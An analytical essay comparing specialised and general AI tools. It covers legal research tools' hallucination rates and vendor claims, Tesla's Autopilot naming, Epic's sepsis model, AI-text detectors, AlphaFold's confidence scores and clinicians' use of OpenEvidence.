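The publishers' own quality signals don't always help users catch errors. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave a standard for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022, citing a later case that described the old standard. No court had overturned that later case, so it carried a positive symbol from Shepard's, the LexisNexis service that tracks whether decisions are still good law. The symbol was correct for the cited case but didn't apply to the tool's claim.

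Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, this apparent safeguard hides the source of the claims that most need checking.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misread them, so a better underlying model might have helped it more than a better database. False premises caused little trouble, since both tools and GPT-4 often corrected the user's mistake.

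### The publishers' replies

LexisNexis, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, treated the study as good news because its tool had answered accurately more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. It said it had never promised perfection, only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations. The company told Legal Dive that "linked" means users can open the source through a hyperlink, and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate.

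On that reading, the promise is that the cited document exists. An answer could cite a real case for the opposite of what the court decided and still satisfy it. Few lawyers would guess this from the phrase "hallucination-free". LexisNexis may have seen the problem. Its reply contains a sentence almost identical to the one Magesh and colleagues quote, but with "authority-backed" in place of "hallucination-free". On another page, LexisNexis calls its citations "real, verifiable" and says the tool reduces the risk of hallucination.

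Thomson Reuters had a stronger complaint about the study's first version, which covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The company told Law360, for *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that the researchers should have tested AI-Assisted Research instead. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) adds that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim of reducing hallucinations "to nearly zero" without saying that it was about the Westlaw tool.

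Both objections were fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, the tool it recommended. It granted access after the first results came out, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as the tool the company had called unsuitable.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, then replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's internal tests showed accuracy of about 90% on the questions customers really ask. He suggested that the study had included kinds of question that customers rarely or never put to the tool. Both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose and didn't claim to measure the error rate in everyday use. But the study also found high hallucination rates on general questions of law, including bar exam questions, and outsiders can't examine the company's tests.

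Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that an error does little harm if lawyers read the cases they cite, and that they should check every answer even if only 1% were wrong. According to Dahn, Thomson Reuters put "AI" in the product's name to encourage checking. However, some lawyers may pay more attention to the word "Westlaw" in the name.

### ChatGPT with web search

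Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published two reports on legal products in 2025. The first, in February, covered tasks such as summarising documents and marking up contracts. It evaluated tools from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). It didn't include a general model, and adding one was the most common request Vals AI received afterwards.

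Vals AI's October report, *VLAIR* (2025), compared ChatGPT, which had web search, with three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and Vals AI discarded one because of a mistake in its wording. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions using any research tools they liked except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

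ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, which was also the average for the legal products, whose scores ranged from 78% to 81%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi. The legal products beat ChatGPT by an average of six points on authoritativeness, which measures whether an answer cites relevant and valid law. When Vals AI combined these marks with a smaller one for presentation, all four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

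An accuracy score of 80% is an average mark, not the share of answers that were right, because markers gave each answer between 0 and 3 points. A product could get 80% by answering four fifths of the questions perfectly and the rest completely wrong, or by earning 3 points on two fifths of them and 2 points on the others. In the second case, every conclusion would be correct but most answers would contain a minor flaw. LLRX's review infers from the scores that roughly one response in five contains errors, which doesn't follow. For the same reason, we can't compare these scores with the percentages from Magesh and colleagues to see how much the tools improved.

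ChatGPT and the legal products were nearly tied in accuracy overall, but their results differed by type of question. ChatGPT was more accurate than the average legal product on five of the ten types and equally accurate on one. It also did as well on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction as on the rest, while everyone else did significantly worse on them. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. ChatGPT identified the two states whose laws were still in force, though it cited only an article. The legal products either found no such laws or missed some of the states.

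On a question about limits on campaign contributions, ChatGPT suggested looking at the Federal Election Commission's website, while all three legal products gave the correct limits. Every AI product did poorly on a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker". Some answered as if it were about real estate, whereas the lawyers realised that it concerned securities and got full marks.

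The report leaves out the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If companies withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will make legal products look better as a group than they are. But LexisNexis and Westlaw have exceptionally large collections, so their tools might have beaten ChatGPT by more than the smaller companies' tools did.

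The method may also have understated the legal products' performance, because Vals AI asked each question in a single message and didn't use any of their built-in workflows, which guide a user through a particular kind of task. Vals AI also had a customer relationship with at least one of the participants, although it doesn't say which.

Alexi's press release shows how a company can present such results in its favour. Alexi compares its accuracy with the lawyers' 71%, but compares itself with ChatGPT on citations and response rates rather than accuracy. It says ChatGPT's non-response rate was four times higher. In the report, out of about 200 questions, ChatGPT couldn't find the right documents for 8 and Alexi couldn't for 2.

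### Better citations or better analysis

A tool can also affect the quality of a lawyer's finished work, which tests of its answers don't measure. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which law students completed six assignments of the kind junior lawyers do. For each assignment, students had Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval, made by vLex), OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. The general model, o1-preview, had no retrieval, but it was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

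LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved the overall quality of the 127 students' work on four of the six assignments. The gains were 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and 10% to 28% with o1-preview, which also improved the depth of legal analysis on three assignments. But the work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, compared with 3 for Vincent AI. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate overall was mixed.

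The specialised tool therefore led to safer citations, while the general model led to better analysis. The difference in hallucinations, 11 to 3, could be due to chance. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucinate, and each hallucination were independent of the others, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) claims that Vincent AI hallucinated even less than the students who worked without AI, but the researchers' summary in an earlier version of the paper says that the two groups produced roughly the same number of hallucinations.

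Schwarcz and colleagues expected that combining retrieval with a reasoning model would work better than either alone. Legal publishers and general AI companies can both do this, so the trial is a better guide to what each technique adds than to which kind of product a lawyer should buy now.

The comparison also depends on which general model is used. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three general products on Indian contract law. Their high-confidence error rates, which count wrong answers given with high confidence, were 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. The test included no specialised tool, but with differences this large, a legal product could easily do better than one general model and worse than another.

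The publishers have also replaced the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covered neither LexisNexis's Protégé nor the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released in August 2025, and advises reading the study's results with caution. That is sensible, but the study's age doesn't show that the new products are reliable.

### Lawyers who filed false citations

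LLRX's early 2026 review reported nearly 1,000 documented cases of someone submitting AI hallucinations to a court. The best known involve ChatGPT, but a few involve tools made for lawyers.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (Central District of California, 2025), lawyers from two firms filed a ten-page brief in which about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited authorities didn't exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing this part of the case, couldn't find two of the citations and asked about them. The lawyers removed those two and sent back a brief that still contained about half a dozen errors. Wilner threw out the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that the false authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and had almost ended up in a judicial order.

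The case is weak evidence about legal tools, because we don't know which tool made the errors. Wilner's order mentions only "various AI tools". According to the ABA Journal, the lawyer who prepared the research told the court that it relied on CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, so the invented cases may have come from Gemini, a general model. The lawyers at the second firm also didn't know that their colleague had used AI, so they were trusting the colleague rather than an AI tool.

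*United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit (2026) decided in April, is clearer. A court-appointed lawyer filed two briefs for a man appealing a drug-trafficking sentence. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026), the judges began to suspect AI when they saw the first brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court removed the lawyer from the appeal and refused to pay for the work, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

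These errors are more like the *Robers* answer than the invented cases people associate with ChatGPT. They also show a limit to Dahn's argument that checking makes errors fairly harmless. Dahn reported that lawyers said they would never trust an answer they knew AI had generated. At least one lawyer knew that AI had generated the output and still didn't check it properly.

We can't tell how much the Westlaw name contributed to the lawyer's reliance on CoCounsel. EDRM's *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?* reports that he said he had never before used CoCounsel in this way for an appeal and was otherwise unfamiliar with it. Someone with no experience of a tool's mistakes may well rely on the publisher's reputation, but a lawyer might also skip the checks because of a deadline or because a staff member was supposed to do them.

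Counting the bad filings that courts catch wouldn't show which kind of tool is more accurate, because nobody counts the filings in which lawyers used AI and got everything right. Suppose courts catch 50 bad filings by users of specialised tools and 50 by users of general models. If lawyers used specialised tools for 100,000 filings and general models for 10,000, the rate of bad filings caught would be ten times as high for general models.

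Courts also catch some errors more easily than others. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, in which opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. Anyone who searches for a fake case will discover the problem, but a real case that doesn't support the argument can go unnoticed. If specialised tools make more of these less visible errors, court records will understate their share of the problem.

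Even an accurate rate of bad filings would reflect both the tool's errors and its users' failure to check. For example, a specialised tool might put an error in 10% of drafts, and its users might leave 40% of drafts unchecked. A general model might put an error in 20% of drafts, but its users might leave only 20% unchecked. If checking always catches the error, 4% of filings will be wrong in both groups. The specialised tool makes half as many errors, but its users' extra trust cancels out the benefit, and nobody could tell this from a list of sanctions.

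## Do single-purpose tools perform as their names and advertising suggest?

Claims about a single-purpose tool should be easier to check than claims about a legal or medical assistant, which answers too many kinds of question for one figure to describe its performance. But makers of single-purpose tools have still oversold them. Tesla gave its driver-assistance system a name that suggested the car could drive itself, and Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate without adequate evidence. The first version of a widely used sepsis predictor did much worse in an outside test than its maker's figures suggested, though the second version has roughly matched them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has largely performed as well as its reputation suggests.

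### What drivers infer from "Autopilot"

Many cars can steer within a lane and keep their speed and their distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale where Level 5 needs no driver. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) asked 2,005 US drivers which activities they thought would be safe while a Level 2 system was running. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five names, chosen at random: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. The interviewers didn't mention the carmakers or describe the systems.

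*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) summarises a survey by its publisher, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, about what people thought they could safely do while using driving systems with different names. Respondents were more confident about "Autopilot" than any other name for every activity. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, and 6% thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the others.

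None of the five systems could reliably manage steering and speed in all situations, and all required an attentive driver. Super Cruise was the only one that didn't warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were watching the road. Yet drivers were most willing to let go of the wheel with one of the four systems that did warn them.

The survey is good evidence about the name's effect, since respondents had little other information. However, some probably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's, and Tesla's reputation may have affected their answers. Few had driven a car with a Level 2 system, so the survey can't show what owners believe after months of use.

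Some owners did misuse Autopilot. In March 2019, a Tesla drove under the side of a lorry trailer in Florida, killing the driver. Investigators reported in their preliminary findings that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel, although Tesla's manual called the steering function "hands-on". The name may have contributed to the misuse, but so may many earlier trips without incident.

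A system's design may also affect how people use it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla vehicles. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, and others switch off. When asked about situations that most people would find unnerving, owners whose systems stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep driving hands-free. The owners had chosen different brands, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

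### The California case

Tesla's advertising suggested greater capability than the name did. From May 2021, its website described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars couldn't do this then and still couldn't when the department ruled on the matter.

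An administrative law judge heard a California case against Tesla in July 2025 and concluded that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

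In February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had avoided a suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*). Tesla had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. According to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), the company argued that nobody could buy or use either feature without repeatedly reading that the car was not autonomous. It added that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor.

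Tesla identifies a gap in the evidence, because Teoh's survey shows what people infer from the name before they have read any warnings, and Tesla's customers had the warnings too. But a warning helps only if people read it and give it more weight than the name, and Tesla's argument doesn't show that customers did either.

Private buyers have had less success than the state so far. Some Californians accuse Tesla of falsely claiming that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they couldn't sue as a class, because they couldn't show that every buyer had seen the claim. The court didn't decide whether the claim was false, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains. This is less of a problem when the claim is in a product's name, since almost every buyer sees the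 name.

The same month, Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. In April, Dutch regulators had approved a version more restricted than the American one, while stating that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". The two versions surely differ much less in capability than their names suggest.

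### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert if the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets.

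Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. Here, it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

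In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63. The table shows the results when they counted any score of 6 or more as an alert.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and still raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had already treated many of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, and only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. The model therefore flagged 38 patients for each one the alert might have helped.

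The table also shows why accuracy can be a poor measure of such a tool. The model classified about 80% of the stays correctly. Because sepsis is uncommon, a model that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93% of them, but it would have missed every case.

Epic replied that its system had helped save thousands of lives and that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also cited a hospital study associating the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Epic is right that a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than 67% of the cases. Changing the threshold also wouldn't affect the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account.

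### Why Epic's figures were so different

Epic's accuracy figure reflected how it defined and timed sepsis, not simply a miscalculation. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health authorities use, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

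This matters because a model can do well on Epic's definition by using signs that doctors are already worried. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, another Michigan researcher, suspects some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicions. If a patient's score rises after a doctor orders a blood culture, the score may be accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises another evaluation, in which the first model's AUC was 0.62 overall but fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when the researchers kept only predictions made before treatment began.

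So a hospital that read Epic's figure and understood what an AUC is could still have formed the wrong expectation if it didn't know what the model was predicting and when.

### What clinicians thought of it

*End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten doctors and nurses at a Chicago hospital that still used the first version of the system in late 2023. All five who dealt with it once a day or less viewed it positively. Of the five who dealt with it several times a day, one was positive, two were neutral and two were negative.

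This would make sense if false alarms had lowered people's trust. But the sample was only ten people. The frequent users objected that the alerts disrupted their work and came with no explanation of what had triggered them, so they may have been complaining about the interruptions more than the accuracy. More experienced clinicians also tended to be less positive, perhaps because they were confident of spotting sepsis themselves.

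The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. This was during the first wave of COVID-19, when patients were unusually sick and staff were overstretched, so even accurate alerts might have been a burden.

False alarms are easier to notice than missed cases. A nurse who answers an alert and finds a patient without sepsis knows the alert was wrong. When the model misses a case, no alert appears, and the staff who eventually diagnose the patient may never check what score the model gave. Clinicians could therefore find the alerts annoying without realising that the model was missing two thirds of cases, and some might even conclude that it was oversensitive but safe.

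### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, a large set of decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at three Tufts hospitals without local tuning.

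| Test | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tufts, 2024 | 2 (untuned) | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version performed better than the old one at all four health systems, and Epic's own figures for it (0.83 to 0.86) were close to what the outside researchers found. It still performed fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

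Even so, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, largely because sepsis is rare. At Mass General Brigham, about 3% of encounters involved sepsis, so a model that wrongly flagged only a small share of the other 97% would still produce many false alarms. The new version also cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

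Tuttle and colleagues show how much a sepsis tool's measured performance depends on whether researchers assess whole hospital stays or hourly predictions. Most evaluations check whether a patient's highest score during a stay passed the threshold. A patient who never develops sepsis but sets off six alerts in a week then counts as one false alarm, although the nurses had to deal with six. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the tool hour by hour, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, reduced the AUC to 0.53.

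The fall was much smaller elsewhere. Wong and colleagues also assessed individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within the next 12 hours. Their hospitals had tuned the model, and Tuttle and colleagues' method compared patients at the same point in their stays, which is a harder test. Both approaches are defensible, but a buyer who sees only "AUC 0.86" will probably expect the model to work better for nurses than it does.

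None of these studies shows that the new version saves lives. They also provide no evidence in favour of the old version, which more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using in August 2025. A doctor who hears that "the Epic sepsis model" has improved would need to find out which version the hospital uses.

### A detector that is "98% accurate"

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the company, alleging that it lacked evidence for the figure. The Commission also alleged that the tool's model had been developed for academic writing and did far worse on general text.

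Even a true accuracy figure of 98% doesn't show how often a detector flags human writing as AI-written, which is what a teacher most needs to know. Accuracy combines this mistake with the opposite one, missing AI-written text. The share of human-written texts that a detector flags is its false positive rate. Suppose a company tests its detector on 500 human essays and 500 AI essays and gets 980 right, for an accuracy of 98%. The false positive rate in that test could be anywhere from 0%, if all 20 errors were missed AI essays, to 4%, if all 20 were human essays flagged as AI-written.

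If each honest student submits one essay, the number a detector flags is the number of honest students multiplied by its false positive rate. Each additional essay raises a student's risk. With a false positive rate of *f* and *k* essays, the chance that an honest student is flagged at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, assuming that the errors are independent. The table applies this to a university with 10,000 honest students.

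| False positive rate | Honest students flagged on one essay | Flagged at least once in ten essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 956 |
| 2% | 200 | 1,829 |
| 4% | 400 | 3,352 |

In practice the errors may not be independent. If a detector reacts to a particular style, such as the simple, regular sentences of someone writing in a second language, it will flag fewer students but flag the same ones repeatedly. A teacher might then treat the second flag as confirmation of the first, even though both have the same cause.

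How much a flag proves also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and the detector catches all of them but has a false positive rate of 4%. It will also flag 36 of the 900 honest essays, so about one in four of the accused students will be innocent. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the same detector will flag 39 honest ones, and most of the accused will be innocent.

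Teachers will find it hard to learn from experience how reliable an AI detector is. A teacher may never find out who wrote an essay, whereas a nurse can usually find out within days whether a patient had sepsis. Guilty and innocent students will both deny using AI, and a student who confesses under pressure makes the detector look right. A teacher could use a detector for years and become more confident in it, whatever its false positive rate.

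### AlphaFold and its confidence scores

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts it from the sequence of amino acids. General models were not built to work out the positions of thousands of atoms, and AlphaFold does this far better than a general model answering from its own knowledge. A general model asked for a protein's shape would probably do best to run AlphaFold.

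AlphaFold's reputation rests on independent testing, which is much better evidence than a company's own figures. In the CASP competition, organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. Nobody can train on the answers or choose a convenient definition of success afterwards. AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020.

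AlphaFold also gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the prediction around that amino acid would match an experimental structure. When researchers have compared predictions with experimental structures, the high-scoring parts have usually been much more accurate than the low-scoring ones.

Confidence scores for separate parts of a predicted protein are more useful than an average. Two predictions might both average 80, with one scoring 80 throughout and the other scoring about 90 almost everywhere but 30 in one loop. A biologist who wants to design a drug that binds to the loop should not rely on the second prediction, though it may be excellent for studying the rest of the protein. Very low scores can also be informative, because they often mark stretches that have no fixed shape.

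Some high-scoring parts still turn out to be wrong. A protein may also change shape when it binds to another molecule, and a high score for one shape doesn't rule out others. AlphaFold gives a separate confidence score for the relative positions of different parts, so a user who looks only at pLDDT could trust a structure whose two halves are each predicted well but arranged wrongly.

Epic's sepsis score also runs from 0 to 100, but it is much harder to interpret. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. In Wong and colleagues' study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. The same score can therefore call for different responses at different hospitals, and a doctor who moves between them can't tell which from the score alone.

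### When beliefs can follow performance

All four tools were built for a single purpose, so specialisation doesn't explain why AlphaFold's users can judge it better. The main difference is whether anyone can find the right answer without the tool. Biologists can determine a protein's structure by experiment, and hospitals can check their records afterwards to see who developed sepsis. Someone testing a text detector can use essays of known origin, but the teacher who has to act on a flag has no such check.

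Drivers get plenty of feedback, but it can mislead them. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, about 90% of drivers will see no such mistake in their first 1,000 miles, and many will conclude that they can stop paying attention. Experience corrects trust well when errors are frequent and minor, as with sepsis alerts, but poorly when they are rare and serious. For rare errors, users have to depend on someone who has collected results from many cars or hospitals.

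Whoever tests a tool also has to measure what users care about. Epic's figures for the first version of its sepsis model came from a real evaluation, but of a task that was easier and less useful than warning doctors early. Epic trained the second version on a clinical definition of sepsis, and outside testing largely confirmed its figures. This kind of check is possible for a narrow tool because people can agree in advance on what counts as success. But the check on the first version came three years after its release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it.

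Finally, users need to know how far to trust a particular answer. A nurse can't tell from a published average which alert is false, and a teacher can't tell which student is honest. Biologists can at least use AlphaFold's confidence scores to see which parts of a prediction need an experiment. They may not use the scores well, and they have advantages that nurses and drivers lack, including time to check and colleagues who will try to reproduce their results. A driver given a confidence score would still have only seconds to act on it.

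## Why do professionals choose specialised tools?

More than 700,000 American clinicians use OpenEvidence each month. The company says they use it because they trust its answers, which is probably true of many of them. But OpenEvidence is also free and quick, and it links to its sources, so a doctor could use it every day without thinking it more accurate than ChatGPT. The studies that count how often professionals use such tools haven't measured users' trust in them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine.

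### What 271 million questions show

In October 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use one of these tools. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues examined about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that 90% of users returned from one month to the next.

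That is a high rate, but most users could still leave within a year. If a random tenth of users left for good each month, only 28% would remain after 12 months. About three quarters of all the clinicians in the study were active around its final month, but use grew so fast that many of them can't have been using the tool for long.

About a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinicians also asked about fields other than their own, in 35% to 88% of questions depending on the specialty, according to Nonalgorithmic. The share was highest in emergency medicine, but this is probably less alarming than it looks, because an emergency doctor's question about an irregular heartbeat may count as cardiology even though treating irregular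 heartbeats is part of the job.

Doctors sensibly look up what they don't know, but Jeannot points out that these are the questions whose answers they are least able to check. A cardiologist who gets a wrong answer about a skin condition and doesn't notice has no reason to stop using the tool. A high return rate therefore shows that clinicians find the answers useful, but it is weak evidence that the answers are right.

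The study didn't measure accuracy or effects on patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. These interests matter less for a count of questions than for a test of the answers. Jeannot also argues that the tools' reliability on treatment questions is largely unknown, because most evaluations cover diagnosis and exam questions. This slightly overstates the gap, since NOHARM tested whole management plans.

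### When doctors could use anything

The *JAMA* study includes only people who used OpenEvidence, so it can't show whether they preferred it to something else. The randomised trial that Wu and colleagues ran as part of NOHARM comes closer to showing preference. They recruited 101 doctors through social media and academic mailing lists. Each doctor wrote management plans for six cases. The doctors could use conventional resources but no AI for two cases, had a chat window running GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything they liked for the last two. Afterwards, the doctors reported which resources they had used. Wu and colleagues report no question about why the doctors chose a tool or how much they trusted it.

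In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that doctors had chosen its product over every other AI chatbot combined. When doctors had a free choice, they used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and "external" chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in a combined 19.8%. That is a lead of about 45 to 40 across 202 responses. It would have reversed if two of the doctors who used OpenEvidence had used an external chatbot on both of their cases instead.

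The headline also leaves out the word "external", so it hides the fact that the comparison excludes the GPT-5.4 chat window that the researchers supplied. In total, 72 doctors used that window on 222 cases. They had only 144 cases between them in the part of the trial designed around it, so they used it on at least 78 cases in the other parts. Most or all of these were presumably free-choice cases, since the rules banned AI in the conventional part. If so, doctors with a free choice used a general model's chat window considerably more often than they used OpenEvidence.

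They may have used GPT-5.4 because it was convenient rather than because they trusted it more. The window was already part of the study, and some of them had just used it on another case. But convenience could also explain why they used OpenEvidence.

OpenEvidence called the result "revealed preference", the economists' term for inferring people's preferences from their choices. But a choice reflects a preference for the tool as a whole, including its speed. Suppose a doctor believes that a general model is right 92% of the time and a specialised tool 90% of the time. If the general model takes three minutes to give a usable answer and the specialised tool takes 30 seconds, the doctor may choose the specialised tool for nearly every question despite trusting it less.

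The company also said that daily use "cannot be bought, bundled, or engineered into a workflow". *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December the company began offering US hospitals free, system-wide integration with their electronic health records. This integration builds the tool into a workflow, which will make future usage figures even harder to interpret as a sign of trust.

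Five days before OpenEvidence's press release, its rival Doximity advertised the same study in a post titled *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026). Doximity highlighted the safety scores, where it came first. OpenEvidence advised taking the benchmark "with a grain of salt" and highlighted doctors' choices instead.

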